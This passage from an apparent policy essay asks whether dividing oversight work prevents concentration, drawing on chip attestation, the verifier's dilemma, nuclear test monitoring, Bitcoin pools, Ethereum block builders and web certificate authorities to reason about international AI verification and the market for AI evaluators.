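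The processor that controls the AI chip needs attestation too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested a set-up in which this processor comes from Intel and produces its own signed report. A remote checker therefore relies on both Intel and NVIDIA, and neither company checks the other because each vouches for a different part of the machine.

Whoever holds NVIDIA's root signing key could create certificates for a chip that does not exist and make it report anything. A thousand independent checkers could confirm the signature and all be deceived. The Nakamoto coefficient for this layer is therefore 1. A domestic regulator might accept this, since NVIDIA would lose a lot of business if customers caught it forging reports. But its largest customers include the companies under inspection, and China would hardly accept a system in which an American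 company, subject to American law, vouched for American data centres.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that states might revoke the chip maker's authority to approve software and give it to a verifier of their choice. They could also require approval from two rival governments, so that neither could authorise new software alone. Neither change would protect them from a flaw that the designer or factory had secretly built into the chip. Shavit adds that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, and so wants inspectors to look for signs of tampering. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024.

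### Why checkers stop checking

These methods help only if somebody uses them. In 2015, Loi Luu and co-authors described this problem in blockchains and called it the *verifier's dilemma*. The people who run a blockchain's computers are supposed to check one another's work, but they earn money for adding new entries and nothing for checking old ones. If almost all the entries are honest, checking them is a waste of money. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody checks, and cheating becomes safe.

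Suppose a check costs *c*, the reward for catching a cheat is R, and a fraction *q* of jobs are dishonest. A check then earns qR on average, so it pays only if

qR > c, or q > c/R

If a check costs $10,000 and the bounty for catching a cheat is $1 million, checkers will not check while fewer than 1 percent of jobs are dishonest. That threshold rises if checkers have to share the bounty. If ten of them would catch the same cheat and split the money, each can expect only $100,000, so checking is profitable only if more than 10 percent of jobs are dishonest.

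Heavier penalties for the developer may not help either. Suppose a developer gains $5 million by cheating undetected and loses $45 million if caught. Cheating pays whenever the chance of a check is below 10 percent. With a single possible checker, the stable outcome is that the developer cheats on 1 percent of jobs and the checker examines 10 percent. If the penalty rises to $95 million, the checker can cut back to 5 percent, and the developer still cheats on 1 percent. Only a cheaper check or a larger bounty lowers the rate of cheating.

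*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves more generally that if checkers report only "success" or "fail", no system of payments can make it stable for the developer and the checkers to always be honest. When the developer is always honest, a checker can avoid the work of checking by answering "success" every time, which then gives the developer a reason to cheat.

The size of the effect depends on how much checking costs. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found that it was small on the Ethereum blockchain at the time, but projected that it would grow as blocks of entries became larger and took longer to check. Re-running part of an AI model's training costs far more than checking a payment. Rival governments, however, have more reason to check than bounty hunters do. A state that feared a secret weapons programme might value discovering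 it at $10 billion, and would then spend $10 million on a check even if the chance of cheating were only 0.1 percent. The dilemma is therefore more serious for commercial auditors and open networks than for a treaty between great powers.

One remedy is to reward checkers who find errors and fine those who raise false alarms, as *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposes. The fines stop checkers from accusing everybody in the hope of a bounty. But if real errors are rare enough, an honest checker will still lose money.

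*Planted errors* give auditors something to find even when developers are completely honest. If somebody inserts a deliberate mistake into 1 percent of jobs, a check in the example above breaks even, because the bounties for planted errors then average $10,000 per job, the same as the cost of a check. As with the hidden test questions in the TRUST network, somebody has to write the errors and keep them secret, and here that party also pays the bounties. An accreditation body or regulator could do this, but it would need the developers' cooperation to insert false records among the real ones, and it would have to prevent the developers from tipping off a friendly auditor.

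*Paid random checks* avoid the need for secret mistakes. A fund picks jobs at random and pays a checker to examine each one, whether or not the checker finds anything. The checker could still take the fee and do nothing, so the fund has to ask for evidence that only someone who did the work would have, such as hashes of the intermediate results. It can then compare two checkers' answers. *It Takes Two* (2024) develops a system of this kind, called *peer prediction*, with payments that at least cover an honest checker's expected costs. The comparison would fail if the two checkers secretly shared their answers.

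The parties can use a joint coin flip, like the one in the network-tap design, to choose which jobs to check without a trusted organiser. Paying for the checks is harder to decentralize because of the free-rider problem. If most of the money comes from one government or a levy on developers, whoever controls that money can cut the number of checks.

### A network that leaves judgement to each state

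Countries collect evidence of nuclear tests together, but each decides for itself what the evidence shows. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set up a network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, most of which now operate. Some instruments detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and others test the air for radioactive particles. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. The network runs anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017.

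All the data goes to a single centre in Vienna, which passes the raw measurements and its own analysis to the member states. Each state, rather than the centre, decides whether an explosion was nuclear, and can combine the network's data with readings from its own instruments and satellites. If the centre tried to hide a test or invent one, seismologists in many countries could see that its analysis did not fit the measurements. The IAEA's board, by contrast, judges on behalf of all its members.

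Not every state makes full use of this freedom. A country with few seismologists may have to rely on the centre's analysis or an ally's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts a similar reliance in AI, where countries with weak intelligence services might count on the United States and China to watch each other. Judgement would then depend on those two powers, although any other member could build its own expertise and stop relying on them.

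A similar network for data centres would first need a list of what to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats finding the chips as a separate goal from checking what they do. The list would have gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether somebody could break an agreement by using consumer graphics cards.

The network would also need instruments inside data centres. Other countries can detect the tremors from an underground explosion without the responsible government's cooperation. A data centre gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, but a forbidden training run looks the same from outside as a permitted one. States would have to let one another attach power meters and network taps, and let inspectors confirm that nobody had tampered with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates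 on-site inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Instruments could monitor the sites between inspections.

A centre could then send the power readings and traffic hashes to every member at the same time, with little risk to trade secrets. But hashes are much harder to use than seismic data, which seismologists in Norway and China can each study to reach their own conclusions. States that receive a hash learn only that some data passed through a cable. To find out what the data was, they would need the right to demand it from the developer and a secure place to replay it.

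If there were only one such facility, every state would depend on whoever ran it. Members could avoid this by building several, each run by a different group of states, and letting any member send in its own tests and receive only the results. A developer would then have to bring its model and data to each facility that challenged it, and each additional facility would be another place they could leak from.

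## Does dividing the work prevent concentration? Evidence from blockchains

A monitoring network for data centres would divide the work among instruments, a central office and the member states. Dividing the work might prevent any one party from controlling it, or control might concentrate in whichever role is hardest to fill. Blockchains are a good test because their designers set out to do without a trusted party, and anyone can use the public ledgers to count who did what.

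### Why Bitcoin miners join pools

Bitcoin records payments in batches called blocks, about one every ten minutes. *Miners* run computers that race to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and collects a reward. A miner with 1 percent of the world's mining power wins about 1 percent of the races.

Most miners are far smaller than that. Bitcoin adds about 52,560 blocks a year, so a miner with one 52,560th of the power wins one block a year on average. If a block is worth $250,000, that is a decent income, but in 37 percent of years the miner would win nothing and still have to pay for electricity. In a *pool*, miners combine their power and share the rewards in proportion to the work each has done. A pool with 20 percent of the power wins about 10,500 blocks a year, give or take 1 percent, and the small miner's share still comes to about $250,000, less the pool's fee.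 EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) reports that miners outside pools had won 41 blocks that year by November 28, fewer than one in a thousand.

This explains why there are pools, but not why there are so few big ones.

| How the miner works | Blocks expected per month | Typical monthly variation |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with one 52,560th of the power | 0.08 | 346% |
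| In a pool with 1% of the power | 44 | 15% |
| In a pool with 10% | 438 | 5% |
| In a pool with 30% | 1,314 | 3% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from joining some pool, and a hundred pools of 1 percent each would provide most of it. Big pools also attract miners because they can more easily afford to pay a fixed rate for work and absorb the losses from bad luck.

A pool's operator usually decides which payments go into its blocks. An operator with more than half of all mining power could add blocks faster than everyone else combined, which would let it exclude other people's payments and reverse its own. In June 2014 a pool called GHash.IO reached about half, and by some counts briefly passed it. Some miners, including BitFury, one of the largest, moved mining power elsewhere. The operator promised in July to stay below 40 percent, its share fell, and the pool closed in 2016.

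Defenders of Bitcoin cite this as proof that users will leave a party that grows too powerful. But leaving was unusually easy, since anyone could look up the pool's share and a miner could switch pools in minutes. Miners also had a lot to lose if people stopped trusting Bitcoin.

The miners who left also did not stay dispersed. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) found that the two largest pools together had less than 30 percent of mining power in May 2017 and more than 55 percent in December 2023. Foundry, the largest pool today, mined its first blocks only at the end of 2020. The shares below, from Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, cover roughly a week in about October 2026.

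| Pool | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Foundry USA | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 21.0% |
| F2Pool | 16.4% |
| ViaBTC | 9.8% |
| SpiderPool | 7.0% |
| All others | 19.2% |

These shares give a Herfindahl index of about 1,620 and a Nakamoto coefficient of 3. Individual pools' shares vary a good deal. In late May, Hashrate Index put Foundry at 31.6 percent and AntPool at 15.3. But overall concentration is steadier, and D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* reports a Herfindahl index of 1,552 for the year ending in mid-2026.

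There may also be fewer independent pools than names on the list. Several smaller pools have been sending their miners almost the same draft blocks as AntPool, and b10c suspects that they pass on AntPool's work under their own names. If the pools on b10c's 2025 list were still doing so in October 2026, AntPool's real share was about 32 percent, the Herfindahl index was about 2,150 and the coefficient was 2. Nobody outside the pools can confirm this, but it is the same problem as the shared foundation, here in a closely watched market where every block is public.

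### Ethereum's division of labour

Ethereum's developers tried to deal with concentration by splitting a role in two. Since September 2022, Ethereum has used a lottery to choose who adds each block. Entrants must deposit, or *stake*, at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the winner is called the *proposer*.

The person who assembles a block decides the order of its transactions and can profit from that choice. Suppose a customer has asked to buy a large amount of a token, which will push its price from $100 to $105. The person assembling the block can buy first at $100, let the customer's purchase go through, and then sell at $105. This is called a *sandwich attack*, and it leaves the customer with a worse price. In *SoK: The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value*, Mancino and Sevim trace the first warning to a trader's Reddit post in August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched.

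Finding such opportunities within seconds takes skill and fast equipment. If every proposer had to do it, the experts would earn more per ether than everyone else, and ordinary owners would hand their stakes to the experts. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, put forward *proposer-builder separation* as a solution. Specialists would build the blocks and bid for the right to have them added, so a proposer with a home computer could earn almost as much as an expert by taking the highest bid. It works as follows:

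1. Users send their transactions to a public waiting list, called the *mempool*, or privately to a service that passes them on.
2. *Searchers*, who are automated traders, look for profitable trades and send them to one or more builders.
3. *Builders* arrange all this into complete blocks. Each offers the proposer a payment for choosing its block.
4. A *relay* checks that the blocks are valid and shows the proposer the highest bid, along with a summary of the block that does not reveal the transactions.
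5. The proposer signs the summary, and the relay then releases the full block.

The auction takes about 12 seconds. Relays are a new kind of trusted intermediary in a system meant to do without them. They exist because builders and proposers do not trust each other. A proposer who could see inside a block might steal its trades, and a builder might promise payment for a block that turned out to be invalid.

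The separation was supposed to keep proposers dispersed, and they have remained much more dispersed than builders. In *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, Mizrach and Yoshida (2025) found that the top three builders produced 85.9 percent of all blocks between January 2024 and April 2025.

| Who was counted | Period | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Miners, who built and added blocks themselves | Month before the 2022 change | 1,245 |
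| Proposers | Month after | 1,009 |
| Builders | January 2024 to April 2025 | 3,186 |

Block building was about two and a half times as concentrated as mining had been. Concentration was slightly lower among proposers than it had been among miners, but this is weak evidence that separating building from proposing helped, because Ethereum switched from mining to staking at the same time and most proposers had not yet started using outside builders.

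Mizrach and Yoshida also estimated what reordering costs users. Users would have had to pay about 21 cents more per transaction, or $7.2 million a month in total, to be sure of a place in the first quarter of a block. There was more than one sandwich attack for every two blocks. But this harm comes from letting somebody choose the order, and a hundred small builders might reorder transactions as aggressively as three big ones.

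### Why the largest builders stay large

Anyone can become a builder without a licence, and the software is free. In late 2022, no builder had more than 20 percent of the market. By September 2024, two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, had a combined 87.7 percent, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

The usual explanation is private access to transactions. If every builder sees a trade, they can all include it, and competition forces them to pass its value on to the proposer. But a builder with exclusive access to a trade can outbid the others and keep some of that value. Searchers prefer to send their trades to a builder that wins often, because a trade in a losing block earns nothing and may be worthless 12 seconds later.

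Searchers could send a trade to several builders, but any builder that sees it can copy it. Suppose a trade is worth $1,000 and will last for only one block. Sending it only to a builder that wins half of all blocks gives it an expected value of $500. Adding a second builder that wins 5 percent of blocks raises this to $550 if the second builder is honest. If the chance that the second builder will steal the trade is more than about 9 percent, the searcher does better to leave that builder out. A second builder that wins 30 percent of blocks would be worth including unless the risk of theft were above 37 percent. A newcomer therefore has to be much more trustworthy than an established builder to get the same access.

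Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how much of builders' income depends on such arrangements. They grouped trades made between September 2023 and August 2025 into 164,249 *order flows*, each made up of the transactions that use a particular program on the blockchain. A flow isn't exclusive just because most of it goes to the biggest builder, which wins most of the blocks anyway. So for each week they compared the share *p* of a flow's payments that went to each builder with that builder's share *s* of all blocks:

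D = Σ p ln(p/s)

In a market where one builder has 40 percent of the blocks and another has 60 percent, a flow that splits its payments in the same proportions scores zero, and one that gives 90 percent to the smaller builder scores 0.55. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each week's score by the square root of the flow's payments, so that tiny flows would not look exclusive by chance, and then added up the weekly results.

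Only 75 flows passed their threshold for exclusivity, but these brought in 70.5 percent of builders' trading revenue, though the threshold misclassified some of the 175 known flows used to set it. *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (Pahari and Canidio, 2025) supports this finding with different evidence. It examines 15,097 candidate blocks, most of which lost their auctions and would normally never have become public. Transactions held by only one builder accounted for 77 to 84 percent of the fees in winning blocks. The data come from one relay and cover eight minutes in December 2024, so the exact figure could easily differ on another day.

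Pahari and Canidio also found that senders who dealt with only one builder sent the vast majority of exclusive transactions, but accounted for only 7 to 8.4 percent of the value of those that made it into the ledger. The rest of the value came from senders who used different builders for different transactions. The searchers with the most valuable trades therefore seem less locked in than the term "exclusive" suggests, even though each such trade usually goes to one builder at a time.

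Azar, Casillas and Farboodi (2025), in *Natural Centralization in Decentralized Finance*, explain why a builder can keep some of the profit instead of paying it all to the proposer. Suppose one builder's block is worth $1,000 because it contains a private trade, while every rival's block is worth $100. If the proposer asks for too much, the builder can hold the trade back and offer it to the next proposer 12 seconds later. The first proposer may not win the lottery again for months, so it has good reason to settle for much less than $1,000. The threat fails if the trade is public, because the proposer can get the same $1,000 from another builder, and it is weaker if rivals are likely to discover the trade soon.

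To test this, Azar and colleagues used 50 hacks of financial programs and nine days of market crisis, including the collapse of the exchange FTX. They chose these events because each changed the amount of private information without being caused by bargaining between builders and proposers. Liberty Street Economics' *The Origins of Market Power in DeFi* (2025) explains that a hack creates private opportunities for people who know about it early, while a crisis brings a rush of both private and public trades. A 1 percent rise in the value of private transactions increased the builder's share of the profit by 0.57 percent, while a rise in the value of public transactions lowered it.

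Azar and colleagues conclude that a few intermediaries can come to dominate even where nothing stops others from entering, but their experiment measures how builders and proposers divide the money. Their theory implies that private information also reduces the number of builders, and the shares of Titan and Beaverbuild support this. On average, the builder kept only 5 percent of a block's revenue and the proposer 95 percent, though in one block in twenty the builder kept 29 percent or more.

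Private access also seems to matter more for becoming a leading builder than for remaining one. Zhang and colleagues found that the shares of Titan and Beaverbuild rose and fell with their exclusive income until October 2024, but much less afterwards. A small builder called "I can haz block?" received 97 percent of a flow worth 5,715 ether and hardly grew. By then, searchers went to the big builders because of their size. Titan and Beaverbuild also sometimes paid proposers more than their blocks had earned, which a small rival could not afford to do for long.

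Zhang and colleagues' claim that centralization is an inevitable outcome of Ethereum's present design goes further than their evidence, which consists of correlations in one market over three years, with no comparison market. The largest block builder has also changed several times. By January 2026, a joint project called BuilderNet, whose founders include Beaverbuild, was making 25.5 percent of blocks and had taken over much of Beaverbuild's business. BuilderNet's members share transactions inside secure hardware so that no member can read them, but users must then rely on the chip maker. As of November 2025, Pahari and Canidio put Titan's share at about half of all blocks and the top three builders' combined share at over 90 percent.

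### Reading the chain through somebody else

Builders control what goes into the ledger, but most people also depend on someone else to tell them what is already in it. In a January 2022 essay, *My first impressions of web3*, Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, argued that people do not want to run their own servers and that a phone or web browser cannot store and check a whole blockchain. Apps therefore get this information from companies that run servers, and at the time nearly all of them used Infura or Alchemy. The apps generally did not verify the data they received.

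Marlinspike had made a digital artwork that showed a different picture depending on where people viewed it, and its ownership was recorded on Ethereum. OpenSea, the largest marketplace for such works, removed it from its site. It then also vanished from his digital wallet, because the wallet got its list of artworks from OpenSea. The blockchain still recorded him as the owner, but hardly any software would show the artwork.

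Buterin replied that Marlinspike had described the present fairly but was too pessimistic about the future. A *light client* is a third option between running a full server and trusting somebody else's. It is a small program that checks a server's answers against signatures from Ethereum's proposers. Koegler's *SoK: Current State of Ethereum's Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation* describes the committee of 512 randomly selected participants that Ethereum pays to supply these signatures. A working light client called Helios came out later in 2022, so Buterin was right that the technology was close.

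A light client can detect when a server gives false information about who owns something. It would not have restored Marlinspike's picture, because OpenSea's list was never part of the ledger. Light clients also help only if wallet makers include them, and users who see no difference have little reason to ask for them, much as checkers in the verifier's dilemma have little reason to check.

Default settings also steer how people send transactions. Canidio and Pahari (2025) report in *Becoming Immutable* that the popular wallet MetaMask sends transactions to its own private service unless the user changes the setting. Four of the five main private services say they share transactions with several builders, but MetaMask's does not disclose its practice. In the same eight minutes of data, 21 percent of ordinary users' transactions appeared in at least one candidate block but not in the winning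 one, so they had to wait. About 30 percent of those had each gone to only one builder, which lost. Users gain nothing from this arrangement, and most probably never knew about it.

### What the separation protected

Ethereum's defenders can accept nearly all of these figures. In his 2021 essay *Endgame*, Buterin predicted that block building would become centralized, and argued that this was tolerable as long as checking blocks took little computing power and remained widely distributed. A builder cannot spend other people's money or invent coins, because thousands of computers would reject any block that did so. It can only leave transactions out, delay them or put them in a harmful order.

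Builders would struggle even to keep a payment out for long, because one willing builder, however small, is enough to include it, as long as that builder sometimes wins a block. If the three builders with 85.9 percent of blocks all refused somebody's payment, the others would still produce about every seventh block, and the payment would wait about 85 seconds on average. If the builders that refused had 99 percent, the average wait would be 20 minutes.

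Proposers can also make their own blocks instead of using builders. In December 2025, about 92.5 percent of blocks came through the builder auction, and proposers made the rest themselves. Azar and colleagues counted 189,126 proposers but only 109 builders. Proposers are less dispersed than that count suggests, since many act for the same few services. Lido, which pools people's stakes, accounted for 27.7 percent of blocks, and the exchanges Coinbase, Binance and Kraken for another 19 percent. Lido spreads its stake among many separate operators, so whether it counts as one party depends on how much control it has over them.

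Two changes to Ethereum's rules are meant to reduce builders' and relays' power further. The first would run the auction inside Ethereum, so nobody would have to trust a relay. Builders would put down a deposit, and the proposer would be paid even if the builder never delivered the block. Koegler warns that the deposit would make it harder for new builders to enter, and that a rich builder could still outbid everyone. The second change, known as FOCIL, would let a randomly chosen committee list transactions that the next block must include. In April 2026 developers were still testing the first change and had picked FOCIL for the upgrade after it, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 9* (2026).

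FOCIL looks the more promising because it takes away one of the things a dominant builder can do, rather than trying to create more builders. However, a small group of core developers approves such changes, so this remedy for concentration among builders depends on another role that few people hold.

### From block builders to AI evaluators

An AI developer deciding which evaluators to let into its systems is in much the same position as a searcher with a valuable trade. A second evaluator might find something the first one missed, but it might also leak the model. The less an evaluator is likely to add, the more the developer has to trust it before the risk seems worthwhile. An evaluator that has never seen a frontier model has no track record, which gives the developer another reason to choose an established one.

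The Ethereum evidence suggests two ways to weaken the pull toward concentration. Information that every builder could see gave no builder an advantage, so publishing test methods and results, where that is safe, should help new evaluators catch up. The White House did the opposite when it told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. Regulators could also choose the evaluators themselves, because the access that the FRONTIER Act would guarantee helps a newcomer only after someone has hired it.

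Other causes of concentration among builders have no close counterpart in AI oversight. Kwon and colleagues' theorem depends on participants being able to enter anonymously and under several names. Builders can do this, but a licensing body would know who its verifiers were. Builders' income also comes largely from traders' speculative profits, and a builder who bids a thousandth of an ether too little in the auction earns nothing. The second-best evaluator of an AI model still produces a useful report and can charge for it. These differences make it less likely that two or three evaluators would get 90 percent of the work as quickly as builders did.

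If they did, though, the harm could be greater. Ethereum can tolerate having only a few builders because every computer on the network can check whether a block is valid in seconds, whereas nobody can check a safety report that way. An insurer that accepts a certificate without seeing the evidence is like a proposer who signs a summary of a block, except that no network of computers will reject the certificate if it is wrong.

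## Who decides which checkers count? Evidence from web certificates and email

When someone opens a secure website, the browser automatically checks a certificate meant to prove the site's identity and warns the user if the check fails. It can do this only because somebody has already decided whose certificates to accept. Advocates of plural oversight hope that many AI checkers can work side by side without such a gatekeeper. PGP, an encryption program from the early 1990s, was an attempt to manage without one.

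### Vouching for strangers

Public-key encryption gives each person two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key will open it. The difficulty is knowing who owns a public key. If an impostor publishes a key under Alice's name and Bob uses it, the impostor can read whatever Bob sends.

PGP's inventor, Phil Zimmermann, wanted users to solve this problem by vouching for one another. Hansen (2019), a member of the PGP community since 1992, gives an example. He and his friend John Hawley checked each other's keys in person, and Hawley did the same with Peter Anvin. To write to Anvin, Hansen looks up the keys listed under Anvin's name on a public server and picks the one Hawley has signed. Users called the resulting network the *web of trust*.

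A signature means only that the signer believes a key belongs to a certain person. Each user must separately judge how carefully each signer checks keys. By default, GnuPG, a free version of PGP, accepts a key signed by one person the user trusts fully or by three the user trusts a little. Most people can rate a few friends this way and hardly anyone else. Chains of signatures quickly become doubtful as they get longer. If each link has a 90 percent chance of being sound, a chain of three has a 73 percent chance.

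PGP was also hard to use. When Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar tested it on 12 people in the late 1990s, only a third could sign and encrypt an email correctly within 90 minutes. PGP never spread far beyond technical users and people with an unusual need for secrecy.

An attack in June 2019 showed how hard such a network is to repair. Its designers had feared that governments would force the operators of key servers to replace people's keys, so they made servers that could add information but never delete it. Servers around the world compared their records and restored anything missing. But anyone could add a signature to anyone's key, and the attacker added nearly 150,000 to Hansen's, which the servers could not remove. Any copy of GnuPG that loaded the key became unusable.

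Developers had known about this weakness for a decade. Hansen explains that nobody felt qualified to overhaul the servers' software, and that every operator would have had to agree to install a new version. He advised users to abandon the network for a single new server outside it. The network had resisted censorship as intended, but its users were left depending on one server because nobody had authority over all of them. If 30 hospitals share an AI test and somebody finds a flaw in it, they will also need a way to make every hospital replace it.

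### Any authority can vouch for any site

Websites use *certificate authorities*, which are companies, non-profits and government bodies that confirm who controls a web address. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava (2024), in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, describe how the system works:

1. A website's owner asks an authority for a certificate. For the most basic kind, the authority checks only that the owner controls the address.
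2. The authority signs a certificate that links the address to the site's public key.
3. When somebody visits the site, the browser follows a chain of signatures from that certificate up to a *root* authority.
4. If the root authority is on a list built into the browser or operating system, called a *root store*, and the certificate is valid, the page opens.

This procedure doesn't tie a website to a particular authority. Even if a bank buys its certificate from the most careful authority, browsers will also accept a forged one from the most careless. If 50 authorities each have a 1 percent chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent, and every website is exposed to that risk.

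In July 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and forged certificates for Google and many other sites. Browsers accepted the Google certificate even though Google was not a DigiNotar customer, and somebody used it to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but kept quiet about it. When the news came out in late August, the main browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days of one another, and it went bankrupt in September.

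Comodo, one of the three largest authorities, was also breached that March, when an attacker got into a partner's account and obtained nine false certificates for sites belonging to Yahoo, Google, Skype and Mozilla. Comodo stayed on the lists. It had cancelled the certificates as soon as it found them, which is a good reason to treat it differently from DigiNotar. But removing Comodo would also have broken far more websites, and it is hard to tell how much that influenced the decision.

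An AI regulator that accepted approval from any licensed verifier would create the same weakness. The danger might be greater than on the web, because developers might look for a lenient verifier, while most website owners do not want a forged certificate in their name.

### The list inside the browser

Hardly any web users have heard of the authorities their browsers accept, let alone inspected them. The very few people who compile root stores, the lists of accepted authorities, choose for everyone else. In *Tracing Your Roots*, Ma, Austgen and colleagues (2021) traced the lists used by about three-quarters of the 200 most common programs that connect to websites, along with other popular software. Nearly all came from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Google has since made its own list for Chrome.

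Many other software makers copy Mozilla's list, but Ma and colleagues found that some copies were almost two years out of date. Mozilla's software could trust an authority for some purposes and not others, while the copies could only accept or reject it entirely. Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system, went back to trusting Symantec certificates after Mozilla had restricted them.

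Symantec's removal showed that browser makers could reject even a huge certificate authority. Symantec had 31.2 percent of the market in February 2015, second only to Comodo, according to TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026). In 2018 browser makers stopped accepting its certificates because it had issued some improperly. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor.

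In 2024, Google, Apple and Mozilla decided to stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, although there had been no single disaster. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome would reject certificates Entrust issued after November 11 but accept earlier ones until they expired. Apple and Mozilla set cut-off dates later that month. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) wrote that Entrust was "disappointed" but understood what had led to the decision.

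Browser makers and certificate authorities write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, but the forum does not decide which authorities to trust. DigiCert, which stood to gain customers from Entrust's removal, says that large browser makers decide this, "especially Google Chrome".

Gatekeepers also find many of the problems. Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* examined 1,690 rule violations and other incidents that became public between 2014 and 2025. Root store staff found 52 percent of them, and the certificate authorities themselves found only 9 percent. In 10 of 16 removals, the authority had a documented pattern of earlier incidents, and the median time from first incident to removal was 3.2 years.

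These figures leave out unreported incidents, but they suggest that the gatekeepers cannot keep up. Mozilla took part in discussing 79 percent of incidents in 2017 but only 8 percent by 2025, when Chrome's share was 18 percent. Microsoft, whose list had the most root certificates, had no recorded comment on any of the 1,690 incidents. A body that licensed AI verifiers could likewise have the power to remove a bad verifier but too few staff to notice one.

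Grindal and colleagues think browser makers represent users well, because their business depends on people feeling safe online and users may switch browsers if too many sites are blocked. Grindal and colleagues also argue that browser makers don't compete in the certificate market, so they gain nothing by excluding an authority unfairly. But Google runs a large certificate authority, Google Trust Services. Apple and Mozilla also dropped Entrust, which suggests that Google had good grounds for doing so. Still, a company that both issues certificates and decides which rivals may issue them has a conflict of interest, even if its certificates are free.

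Established authorities have also tried to use the gatekeepers against new competitors. Grindal and colleagues interviewed a participant in the 2005 meeting that led to the CA/Browser Forum. Comodo had called the meeting with the stated aim to "come up with a plan to kill DV Certs", the basic certificates that cheaper rivals were selling. The authorities at the meeting wanted browsers to require a more expensive check of each website owner's identity. Their argument had merit because some sellers were putting volume ahead of security, but the rule would also have protected the established authorities' prices. Large audit firms could make a similar case to whoever approves AI verifiers.

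### One free authority and many small ones

The cheap certificates survived and later became free. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit funded by companies and donations, has issued free certificates automatically since late 2015. It is now the largest certificate authority, though its share depends on what is being counted.

| What is counted | Period | Leading authorities | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
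| Websites whose authority is known | September 2026 | Let's Encrypt 67.5%, GlobalSign 21.8%, Sectigo 4.9% | About 5,060 |
| Records of certificates in public logs | July–September 2026 | Let's Encrypt 50.9%, Google 15.7%, Amazon 10.7% | About 3,070 |
| The 1,000 most popular websites | To November 2024 | Not listed | About 2,500 |

The website shares come from W3Techs' *Usage of SSL certificate authorities broken down by DNS server providers* (2026), the log records from TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), and the index for popular sites from Ford's *Changing of the Guard in the SSL Certificate Market*. The Nakamoto coefficient is 1 in the first two rows. Let's Encrypt's share of the log records fell by 18.7 percentage points in a year, but this overstates its decline, because the drop came mostly from the company that collects the data beginning to capture more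 of the other authorities' certificates.

Counting visits gives yet another order. Unmitigated Risk's *WebPKI Market Analysis* used Firefox data from June 2025 to rank authorities by how much people relied on them when browsing. Google came first and DigiCert second. Let's Encrypt came third because many of the sites that use it have few visitors. A count of AI audits could mislead in the same way if one checker examined hundreds of little-used models and another examined the two that everybody used.

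*Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) links the concentration among authorities to the small number that browsers accept. That can only be part of the explanation, since the CA/Browser Forum had 55 authorities as voting members in 2023. Price and automation matter more. A computer can confirm in a few seconds that somebody controls a web address, so one non-profit can do it for hundreds of millions of sites.

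Let's Encrypt also has less power than its share suggests, because a site can get a certificate from another authority within minutes. The main danger is a long failure. By 2029 certificates will last at most 47 days, so a site that normally renews after 31 days will have 16 days to find another authority if its own is down.

The same could happen with some AI checks. A non-profit that ran a standard set of automated safety tests for free might soon have most of the market, and developers could replace it fairly easily if it failed. An audit that requires months of interviews and access to confidential records would be much harder to move to another auditor.

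### Logs with different operators

DigiNotar's forgeries went unnoticed for weeks because nobody outside the company had a list of what it had signed. To fix this, Google engineers proposed *Certificate Transparency*, a set of public logs of certificates. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to a log, whose operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to publish it. The authority puts the timestamp in the finished certificate, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates with too few timestamps.

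The logs are *append-only*: an operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or delete old ones. Each log regularly publishes a hash that depends on every entry so far. If the operator alters an old entry, the new hash will be inconsistent with the ones other people have saved. Google, or a small bank, can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never asked for, but logging a certificate does not verify that it is honest.

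A log's operator could still help a forger by signing a timestamp and then hiding the entry. Chrome therefore used to require one timestamp from a log run by Google and one from a log run by another operator. O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, announced that Google's logs would no longer be compulsory and that any two distinct operators would do. The purpose was to cope with an operator that failed or quit. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* now requires timestamps from two logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and from three logs for longer ones, with at least two operators in each case.

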